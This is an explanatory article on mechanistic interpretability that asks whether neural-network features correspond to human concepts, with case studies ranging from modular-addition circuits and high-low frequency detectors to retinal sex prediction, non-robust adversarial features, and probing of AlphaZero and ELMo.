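# Do neural networks use human concepts? Features that no human word describes

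## What does it mean for a network's feature to have no human name?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by correcting the network's errors on examples. Such networks recognise images, play board games at superhuman strength and, as large language models, write text. Engineers choose the training procedure but do not specify what the network should detect in its input. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network has learned, often by finding patterns inside it and naming them in ordinary words, such as "refusal" or "legal terms". Some patterns are hard to name, because a pattern can affect what the network does without matching any word people have. Researchers disagree about how common such patterns are and whether people could learn what they stand for.

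### Activations and directions

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and produces a new list, called its activation for that input. A language model has one activation at every layer for every token (a word or a piece of a word). *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studied two small Pythia language models whose activations had 512 and 1,024 entries. Each activation is therefore a point in a space of 512 or 1,024 dimensions.

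The natural place to look for meaning is a single entry of the activation h(x), called a neuron. A few neurons roughly match one human word, rising at "blue", for example, and staying near zero otherwise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that a single neuron more often responds strongly to several things that people would see as unrelated. Many researchers have therefore moved from neurons to features, which they usually model as directions in the space of activations. A direction φ is a list of numbers as long as h(x). The strength of the feature on input x is the inner product of the two lists, calculated by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results.

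$$\varphi^\top h(x) = \varphi_1 h_1(x) + \varphi_2 h_2(x) + \dots + \varphi_d h_d(x)$$

In a toy example, the activation (2, 0, 1) and the feature direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) have an inner product of 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2, so the feature is present. The activation (0, 3, 0) is larger, but its inner product with the same direction is 0, so the feature is absent. Researchers can also add a multiple of the direction to an activation, or subtract the feature entirely, which is called ablation, and see how the output changes.

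The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks store concepts as directions. Its strong version covers every concept, and its weak version only some. One known awkward case, cited in *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026), comes from work by Engels and colleagues on language models that lay out the days of the week in a circle and use the circle for arithmetic that wraps around. Another difficulty is that a space of 512 dimensions has only 512 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs far more features than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) shows that small artificial networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, as long as only a few features are present at a time. Because of this overlap, nobody can identify the features in an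 activation just by looking at it.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call a "feature": a neuron, a direction, an element of a learned dictionary and a component of a circuit. The word can also mean either the vehicle of a representation (the pattern inside the network) or its content (what the pattern stands for), a distinction that *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) borrows from philosophers and that matters more here. Anyone can name the vehicle, for example as "direction 556 in layer 5". Pierucci and colleagues call this designation, and distinguish it from interpretation, which states in human terms what distinction the pattern marks. A feature has no human name when no word or short phrase accurately describes its content. Some definitions exclude such features. Barez and colleagues allow that a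 concept "need not admit a natural human description", yet they introduce "feature" as a representation of a human-interpretable concept. The question of unnamed features only makes sense if "feature" covers any property that a network represents.

Any direction in a network's activation space, even a random one, has an inner product with every activation, so getting a number from a direction doesn't show that it represents a property. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt three tests for this from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The pattern of activations must carry information about the property, and the network must use that information, so that removing it hurts performance. Misrepresentation must also be possible, meaning that if a researcher patches the pattern into an activation that lacks it, the network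 should tend to mistake the input for one that has the property. These tests don't require a word for the property, but they do require some way to decide whether each input has it, which is harder when nobody can name the property.

### Two ways of looking

A probe starts from a concept that the researcher already has. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) describes a version for image classifiers, called concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues developed. The researcher runs pictures that show the concept and pictures that do not through the network and records the activations. A simple classifier then learns to separate the two groups of activations, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary represents the concept. The researcher shifts activations along that direction and checks whether the network's predictions change.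 Kim and colleagues used this method to find that one network relied on the colour red, among others, to recognise fire engines.

The method depends on good examples. If the basketballs are the only orange objects in the collection, the direction may stand for "orange" rather than "basketball". Freiesleben also notes that somebody would have to supply examples of a concept that people do not have before probing for it, a limit that a better collection would not remove.

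A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts with no concept at all. It is a second, smaller network that learns a stock of directions f₁, f₂, …, usually more of them than the activation has entries, and tries to rebuild each activation x as a weighted sum of a few of them, x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, each weight cᵢ is the inner product of fᵢ with the activation, plus an offset, with negative values set to zero. Training adjusts the directions and offsets to make this quantity small:

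$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i |c_i|$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The right-hand term is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total size of the cᵢ and so pushes most of them to zero. The constant α sets how much accuracy the autoencoder gives up to use fewer directions. Each learned direction is called a latent and is a candidate for a feature of the original network.

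Latents get their labels after they are found. In automated interpretation, a language model reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a label for it. It then uses only the label to predict how active the latent will be on other passages, and the label's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Cunningham and colleagues reported the results for the first five latents of one layer. "The number '5'", a label that also mentioned personal names and some nouns, scored 0.57, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

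The autoencoder needs no list of concepts, but people still tend to judge it by whether its latents get readable labels, as Pierucci and colleagues complain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that using one commits the user to the theory that features are sparse and linear, which a circle of weekdays does not fit easily.

### Machine concepts and human concepts

"Concept" is about as hard to define as "feature". In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) define it as "a unit of knowledge", where knowledge is information that helps with a task and a unit has the irrelevant parts removed. For example, someone who has grasped what a beak is can use it to pick out birds. They test for a concept by checking whether one agent can pass it to another, and whether the second agent then does better at a task. The test doesn't require words. Freiesleben's definition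 relies more on communication, and counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By that standard, "smartphone" was not a human concept a century ago, and a new idea becomes a human concept once a single expert can explain it.

The usual picture, which goes back to Kim, has two overlapping sets, M for what the machine represents and H for what humans do. M ∩ H contains the shared concepts, H − M those that only people have, and M − H those that only the machine has. There are reasons to expect M − H to contain something. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, observe that people share concepts partly because they have to talk to each other, and the networks they discuss were trained without that requirement. A classifier that sorts sweaters from shoes might rely on a fine texture typical of sweaters, a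 dependable cue that people do not use. Freiesleben speculates, without offering a count, that for pure prediction there are probably many more useful concepts that people do not use than ones that they do.

In *We Can't Understand AI using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect that even the concepts people and machines seem to share would prove different on careful inspection. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in an OpenAI model whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. They suggest writing its concept as sentiment with a subscript M, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways nobody has yet worked out.

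Authors also define the sets differently. For Schut and colleagues, M − H includes ideas that people have not learned yet but could. Pierucci and colleagues define H as the part of M that people can adequately interpret, so H excludes human concepts that the network lacks. Their M − H contains only what has no adequate human counterpart, which is a much stricter condition than being new to people. The conclusions that follow from a claim that a feature "lies outside H" therefore depend on how its author defines H.

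### Four cases, and a product of the tool

The simplest case is a feature with an ordinary name. One latent in Cunningham and colleagues' study responded mostly to apostrophes. Ablating it lowered the prediction of the letter "s" more than any other prediction, as expected of a feature that helps the model finish "let's". This is good evidence for a name because the label predicts both when the latent is active and what happens when it is removed. But "apostrophe" is a little too broad, since other latents dealt with the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't".

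Some features have no name, but anyone can learn to recognise them from enough examples. Human languages lack words for many such concepts. Hewitt and colleagues mention the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a cosy warmth that often involves company. English has no single word for it, but English speakers can still learn to recognise it. The clearest case from a machine is in chess, where four grandmasters got better at finding the moves of the program AlphaZero after studying positions chosen to illustrate its concepts. To show that people can learn a feature, researchers have to test them, show them examples, and test them again on cases they have not seen.

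Other features can be described accurately by a formula or a long definition, but not by a word or short phrase. For example, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examined what 36 autoencoders had learned for each of the 26 letters of the alphabet. The result matched "starts with this letter" in only 5% of the 936 combinations. It was usually closer to "has this letter near the start", with a boundary that also depended on the token's language, and none of four simple descriptions fitted it. Nobody has to learn anything to test a written rule, because a computer can apply it to new inputs and count the errors. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description may exist for any concept, but they object on practical grounds, because people who had to spell out what a house is each time could hardly form words like "houseboat" or "courthouse".

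An alien concept, in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, is one that matters to the network's computation and that nobody can translate into terms humans understand. Nobody can give an example with confidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour, but they leave the arguments for this to others. Pierucci and colleagues want researchers to look for untranslatable concepts in trained models, and treat their existence as an open empirical question. A candidate, they say, would be a concept that researchers could reliably locate across many contexts and alter with the same specific effect each time, while every description of it stayed weak or kept changing. Even this would not prove the concept untranslatable, because the next attempt to translate it might succeed. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo astonished expert players with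 the 37th move of its second game against Lee Sedol. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a general concept that people have yet to understand lay behind the move. If that concept exists, it is in M − H, but that does not make it alien.

The remaining possibility is that the tool created the feature and the network contains no such thing. An autoencoder's training rewards accurate copies that use few features, but it does not check whether the network itself treats the learned directions as units. Barez and colleagues list duplicated features, and features that change with the random starting point of training, among the known failure modes. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) argues more broadly that many existing methods do not reliably recover one "canonical" set of features. A readable label does not rule out the problem. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments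 by Menon and colleagues in which latents tracked an interpretable property of the input but had little causal effect on the computation. Researchers can catch such artifacts by retraining the autoencoder from another starting point, trying a different method, and intervening on the network.

The latent with the score of −0.11 shows why these cases need to be kept apart. Its label, "actions performed by a subject or object", gave predictions that ran slightly in the wrong direction. The model that wrote the label may have missed a simple pattern, since Cunningham and colleagues note that such models sometimes struggle with patterns that depend on the next or previous token. Perhaps the right description is three lines long, or a person could learn the concept from twenty examples. The latent may also be an accident of training or, just possibly, something no person could grasp. The score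 doesn't distinguish these possibilities. Telling them apart takes a better labeller, a written rule, a human learner, a second autoencoder or an ablation, and success with one of these settles little about the others. Each question therefore has to be taken separately, and the number of latents without good labels can't be treated as the number of alien concepts.

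## Which features have turned out to lack a name?

Researchers have several times looked inside a neural network and found it using a property that nobody had a word for. They could describe some of these properties in a phrase after looking at enough pictures, but others required a formula. In two well-documented cases, experiments show that networks use a visual cue that nobody can fully describe.

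### A texture contrast

InceptionV1 is an image classifier, and many neurons in its early layers detect obvious features, such as curves. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in one of those layers that the researchers had not expected to find. Each responds when one side of a small patch of the image has fine detail and the other side is smooth or coarse. The researchers chose the name because fine detail has a high spatial frequency, meaning that brightness changes quickly across the image, and coarse patterns have a low one.

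They checked the description in three ways. First they adjusted random noise to make a neuron as active as possible, which always produced an image with a fine side and a coarse side. Then they collected the photographs that activated the neuron most, among them a microphone's lattice and the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head, often against a blurred background. Finally they drew artificial patterns, rotated them and varied the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together the fifteen neurons covered the full circle.

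The neurons often respond at the edge of an object, but "edge of an object" would be the wrong label because they can also respond where the texture changes and no object ends. This is because each detector's weights connect it to two groups of neurons in the previous layer, one for fine textures and one for coarse. The detector adds one group on one side of the patch and subtracts it on the other. The next layer uses the result as one of several signs of a boundary. Of the twenty neurons in that layer with the strongest connections to the detectors, eight help detect boundaries. The researchers found similar neurons in three other image networks, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network.

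The feature had no name, but people can learn to spot it from a page of examples, and the new phrase fits it well. Photographers already had a related word, *bokeh*, for the look of an out-of-focus background. Animals may use a similar cue. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) found neurons in mice that respond to a fine texture in one half of their field of view and a fixed coarse pattern in the other. Andreas Tolias, one of the researchers, said in a University of Göttingen press release that a brain needs such signals to separate an object from its background.

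### Adding with waves

Other features can be described exactly, but only in mathematical terms. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add numbers modulo 113. This means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, much as five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of those right but most of the others wrong. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Memorising the training pairs would not have given it the answers to new ones, so the network must have found a method.

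The method places each number on a circle. For a whole number k, called a frequency, the network represents the input a by the cosine and sine of 2πka/p, where p is the modulus. It does the same for b, then combines the two using a school identity:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

This and the matching identity for sines give the position of a+b on the circle. The network then gives every possible answer c a score, which is a weighted sum over a few frequencies:

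$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k (a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

When c is the right answer, a+b−c is either 0 or p, so every cosine equals 1. For any other c, the cosines differ and partly cancel when added.

For example, if p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the sum is 8, which becomes 1 after subtracting 7. For k = 1, the number 3 has cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and the number 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The identity gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97), or about 0.62, which is also the cosine for the number 1. The scores below for all seven answers use frequencies 1, 2 and 3 with equal weights.

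| c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

The peak is at c = 1. With k = 1 alone, the right answer would still have the highest value, but only 1 against 0.62 for its neighbours. The extra waves widen the gap.

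The network of Nanda and colleagues used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Their formula, with five fitted weights, accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Ablating the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while ablating all the others improved it slightly. Replacing the network's own scores with the formula's reduced the error on unseen pairs by about four fifths. Few descriptions of any feature are this accurate, and no everyday word is nearly as accurate. One neuron's activity, for example, followed a wave of frequency 42, which a formula can describe but which matches no familiar property such as "even" or "large".

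Another trained network may not use this rule to add. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which changing the training settings led to a qualitatively different mechanism for the same task. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that learned to add from pictures.

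The clearest new case from 2026 is modular multiplication. Earlier analyses of networks that learned it found all frequencies in use at once, which suggested a messier method whose features were harder to describe. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a workshop paper, attributes this to the analysis, which had used waves suited to addition. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with the exponents 0 to 5 giving 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Multiplying two of these numbers can therefore be done by adding their exponents, which are called discrete logarithms. For 2 × 6, the exponents are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, and 3⁵ is 5 modulo 7. This matches ordinary multiplication, since 12 − 7 = 5. When the analysis used waves over the exponents instead of the numbers themselves, a few frequencies were enough to describe the network's representation, and its neurons fell into clean groups.

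### Counting characters along a curve

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, can continue a text with a fixed line width and put the line breaks in the right places. People do this by eye, but the model's input is a series of numbered tokens, with no character counts and no margin. It has to work out the lengths of the current and earlier lines, and whether the next word will fit. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how it does this.

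The researchers' first attempts, with probes and patching, went badly. They were looking for a single direction and had not separated the current position in the line from the line width. They then used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 10 million latents. Dozens of these seemed vaguely about line breaks, but reading the passages that activated each one did not show how they differed. The differences became clear only when the researchers wrapped ordinary prose at set widths, from 15 to 150 characters, and plotted each latent's activity against the position in the line. Ten latents were each active over a different stretch of the line, such as about 35 to 55 characters for one and about 45 to 65 for another. The stretches were longer further along the line.

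The ten latents turned out to be pieces of one curve. The researchers averaged the activations for every count from 1 to 150, and the 150 averages traced a twisting path, a little like a helix, almost entirely within six dimensions. The twist keeps neighbouring counts apart without very large activations or many dimensions. If the counts lay evenly along a straight line, either 41 and 42 would be too close to tell apart or 150 would need a very large activation. Giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions.

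Unlike a straight line of counts, the curve can also be rotated. The model has a similar curve for line width, and one of its attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) rotates the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The inner product of the count and the width then peaks when the line is almost full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and the model combines their outputs to estimate how many characters remain.

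Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the model. Removing the six dimensions greatly changed the model's predictions only where a line break came next, and replacing one count with another changed where the model broke the line. They also made the model miscount by inserting "@@" into ordinary prose, which disrupted its prediction of a line break. In the files that programmers use to compare versions of code, "@@" marks a place from which a count may need to start, and some of the heads that normally link back to the last line break also link to "@@". Most of the 180 two-character strings that the researchers tried had only a moderate effect.

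The quantity has an ordinary name, "characters since the last line break". A single latent can be described with a short rule, such as "35 to 55 characters into the line", but describing the curve requires geometry. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeated the analysis on openly available models and found that automated labels often missed what the latents did in counting. A reader relying on those labels would think these latents had no name, although a few words and a range of numbers describe them well.

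### Sex in a photograph of the eye

In 2018 Poplin and colleagues trained a network to predict risk factors for heart disease from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The network could also predict whether the eye belonged to a man or a woman. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, report that its area under the curve was 0.97, which means that, given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, it would identify which was which 97% of the time. Eye doctors did not know that retinal photographs contained this information. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites tests in which ophthalmologists guessed no better than chance.

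The result has held up, though scores were lower on some other groups of patients. Korot and colleagues, doctors who used a tool that requires no programming, trained a network on 173,819 photographs from the UK Biobank health study and got 0.93. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) got 0.80 on a mixed group of clinic patients in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*.

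Attempts to find the cue have had partial success. In the Moorfields photographs, Korot and colleagues' network was right for 85.4% of eyes with a healthy fovea, the small pit that gives sharp central vision, and for 69.4% of eyes with damage there, which suggests that the fovea matters. Heat maps, which mark the areas of an image that most affect a network's output, also highlighted the optic nerve and the main blood vessels. But heat maps don't show which property of those areas affects the output, so ophthalmologists still don't know what to look for.

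Another approach starts from measurements that doctors already make. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a statistical model that combines colour, the shape of the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) and the paths of blood vessels. The paper reports that women's retinas tend to look greener and bluer and to have a more oval disc. In young adults the model scored about 0.78, well short of the networks. The networks may do better because they use cues that nobody has measured, or because they had more data. Korot and colleagues list a model of this kind by Yamashita and colleagues that used 111 photographs, against nearly 1.8 million for Poplin's network. The networks also may not use the differences that the statistical model found, since it was fitted to measurements of eyes and never examined a network. A study published in 2026, *Association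 between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, still describes the deciding features as elusive, even with heat maps and measurements.

So parts of the cue may have ordinary descriptions, but it isn't known whether the rest does. A list of average differences doesn't show that doctors could learn the cue well enough to beat chance. Korot and colleagues add that the prediction itself has no clinical use, and whether such networks lead to medical discoveries is a separate question.

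### Patterns in images that people cannot see

The features that are hardest to describe emerged from research on adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a classifier gets them wrong. In a well-known case, a classifier labeled an altered photograph of a panda a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that such errors arise because classifiers learn real patterns that people do not see. Many researchers had assumed that the networks had picked up meaningless noise from their training images.

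They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to average zero. With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an adversary makes the worst permitted change δ to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

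A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but fails this test, because tiny changes can turn it against the label.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set out of them. They took an image, say of a dog, and chose another class, say cat. They altered the image very slightly until an ordinary classifier classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". To a person, the results look like mislabelled photographs. In one version of the set they picked the new class at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, became a cat. They then trained a new network on the set and tested it on normal images with correct labels. They did this with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and with a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger collection. The table shows the accuracy on normal test images.

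| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10%. The fixed rule gives lower accuracy than the random one but stronger evidence. Its training labels pair everything a person can see in an image with the wrong class, so a network that learned "things that look like dogs are cats" would do worse than chance on the test. The network reached 43.7%, so it must have learned something else that also occurs in normal images.

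Two objections narrow the claim. Gabriel Goh found that in the random version a little of the visible information leaks into the new labels, enough to produce a small amount of accuracy. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that don't rely on non-robust features, and a network trained on them learned nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs", but also confirms that training on images that look mislabelled gives good results on normal ones. Non-robust features therefore explain some adversarial examples but not others.

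It is harder to tell whether the patterns belong to the world. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that a useful pattern can be an artefact, something the processing adds to the input. He used to get a migraine, with a shimmering blind spot, whenever he cycled through a certain forest in Germany on a sunny day. The blind spot was a reliable sign of that forest but not part of it. A pattern may also be real but invisible to people. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that humans can't.

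To tell real patterns from artefacts, Buckner suggests finding out which design choices produce which patterns, checking whether different methods find the same ones, and intervening. Changing a real property should have effects in the world, whereas changing an artefact should not. There is some evidence on whether different methods agree. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the images with fixed-rule labels. The types that did best on normal images were also the most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network, which suggests that they all pick up similar patterns. All five were image classifiers, however, so they could share an artefact.

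Unlike a latent that an autoencoder has invented, an artefact in Buckner's sense is a pattern the classifier really does use. The experiment shows that non-robust features exist, but it doesn't describe any single one or provide a word, rule or set of examples for recognising one. Of the documented cases, these patterns come closest to being candidates for alien concepts, though whether they count as concepts at all is a separate dispute.

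### How the known cases came to be known

Researchers eventually described most of these features with a new phrase, a formula or a curve. But they mostly publish the features they manage to explain, so these cases are weak evidence about how many features in a network can be described. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* raises the worry that its approach might find only "highly-intuitive features", though its fifteen neurons show that the approach can also find somewhat unintuitive ones. Nanda and colleagues chose a task with a known right answer for each of its 12,769 inputs. Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying tasks that a model does well and that researchers can easily check, and warn that their geometric method becomes difficult when nobody knows which quantity to plot.

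Researchers found the two features that still lack a full description in a different way. They had the correct class of each image and the recorded sex of each patient, so they could prove that the images contained this information without knowing what it looked like. Many patterns inside a language model have no such labels to check against. If nobody can explain one of these patterns either, a researcher has little to publish, and it never becomes a known case.

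## What does a probe for a human concept show?

A probe checks whether a classifier can recover, from a network's activations, labels that the researcher already has, much as the retina studies did with photographs. It can therefore only test for concepts the researcher chose in advance. If the network relies on some other property, the probe will miss it or give a middling score to whichever chosen concept tends to occur with it.

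### Matching a network against a list

The simplest method is linear probing. The researcher fits a weight for each entry of the activation so that the weighted sum predicts the label, then tests the weights on new inputs. A good score means that a weighted sum can recover the information from the activations. It doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses that information.

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) adds a question about the output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start with pictures of, say, striped things (30 from a search engine were enough in some experiments) and a set of random pictures. From these they get a direction v for "striped", just as they got one for red in the case of the fire engines. The researchers then take every picture x of a zebra and calculate how fast the network's zebra score h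 would rise if the activation f(x) moved a tiny step along v:

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

The gradient ∇h lists how fast the zebra score changes with each entry of the activation. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive, so it is 0.8 if S is positive for 80 out of 100 pictures. Because even a random set of pictures produces some direction v, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and accept the concept only if the scores differ reliably from 0.5.

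In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) start from the network's units and find the human concept that best matches each one. They use Broden, a collection of images labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, for 1,197 concepts ranging from colours to whole scenes. For each unit, they find the activity level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of image locations and mark the regions above that level. For each concept, they then divide the area shared by the marked and labelled regions by the total area the two cover. A unit counts as a detector if this ratio is above 0.04, and it takes the name of the concept with the highest ratio. This threshold is low, as a made-up example shows. If a unit's regions cover 100 pixels, the label "crosswalk" covers 150, and 10 pixels belong to both, the ratio is 10/240, or about 0.042, and the unit passes.

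Human raters accepted 71% of these labels in the top layer of one network and 37% in the bottom layer. For labels that people had written, the figures were 91% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute the weak result in the bottom layer to Broden, whose colours and textures matched only a minority of the units there. For one unit in a middle layer, the method chose "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Bau and colleagues also warn that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept that Broden lacks, even one that people understand. The fifteen high-low frequency detectors would have had this problem, because every Broden label is an English word and no English word described their feature.

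In another experiment, they rotated a layer of 256 units, which mixes the units together without losing any information, and the number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. The rotated layer can support exactly the same classifications. The number of detectors therefore measures how well single units match the listed concepts, and a low number doesn't mean that the network lacks those concepts.

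### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a good subject for probes because it learned chess only by playing against itself, so it could not have copied human concepts from its training data. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) probed it for concepts such as material, mobility, king safety, threats and space, which Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, calculates scores for. They added 116 concepts of their own, including forks, pins and details of pawn structure.

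For each concept, McGrath and colleagues trained linear probes on positions from human games, at each of the network's 20 blocks of layers and at many stages of its million training steps. A probe scored 1 if it predicted perfectly and 0 if it did no better than a constant guess. As baselines, they ran probes on the raw board position, on the untrained network and on random labels. Many concepts were barely detectable until about 32,000 training steps. After that, scores rose quickly over the first blocks and usually levelled off by about the tenth. A second training run gave similar results. The table adds some details from the longer version of the paper, released in 2021.

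| Concept | What the probes detected |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score for the position | Very little before 16,000 steps; above 0.75 after ten blocks from 64,000 steps on |
| The opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Accuracy rises through the whole network |
| Stockfish's scores for threats and material imbalance | In the trained network, a peak in an early block and a sharp fall later |
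| Number of pawns on squares of the bishop's colour | Low even at its best |

The researchers also fitted a formula that predicts AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the values of the human concepts. Material and space began to matter after 2,000 training steps, while king safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only from about 32,000. In a formula that used only the number of each type of piece, the piece values settled close to the textbook figures after 128,000 steps.

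The probes left much unexplained. A few concepts, many of them about pawns, stayed near zero, perhaps partly because the method favours probes that use few entries of the activation, and pawns are spread over many squares. The levelling-off after the tenth block is more interesting. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later blocks either choose moves or compute features that were not on their list. When they split the activations into parts without using any list, most of the parts in the later layers remained unexplained. They ended by asking whether people could learn something new from the network, a question Schut and colleagues later investigated.

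One set of errors suggests that a probe can pick up a related concept instead of the one it was trained to predict. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong. In all 12 of those where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore an imminent capture because a separate search accounts for it, but AlphaZero's network probably has to account for it directly. In these positions, the probe seems to have recovered AlphaZero's evaluation rather than Stockfish's.

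### A probe can learn the task by itself

High accuracy may also come from the probe rather than the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, an early language model, with probes that identify a word's part of speech. They assigned every word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, so that "cat" might always be a verb. Nothing about language predicts these tags, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on this control task its selectivity.

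| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes seem equally good on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have done nearly as well by memorising. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

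*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks as unlike language. Real words such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives each word a single tag, so the best solution is to memorise the tags. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that did well on another test of selectivity also scored 74.5% on a control task's random tags, and by that measure it would have been the least selective of those compared. The paper questions the assumption that a probe can't use anything in the activations to predict random tags. Activations often make it easy to tell which word they came from, and a probe needs only that to memorise each word's tag.

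Researchers still use the idea, and Barez and colleagues present it as a standard check in 2026. The controls have become more specific. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict when patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. To control for this, the study also trained probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes did better than the probes trained on shuffled labels.

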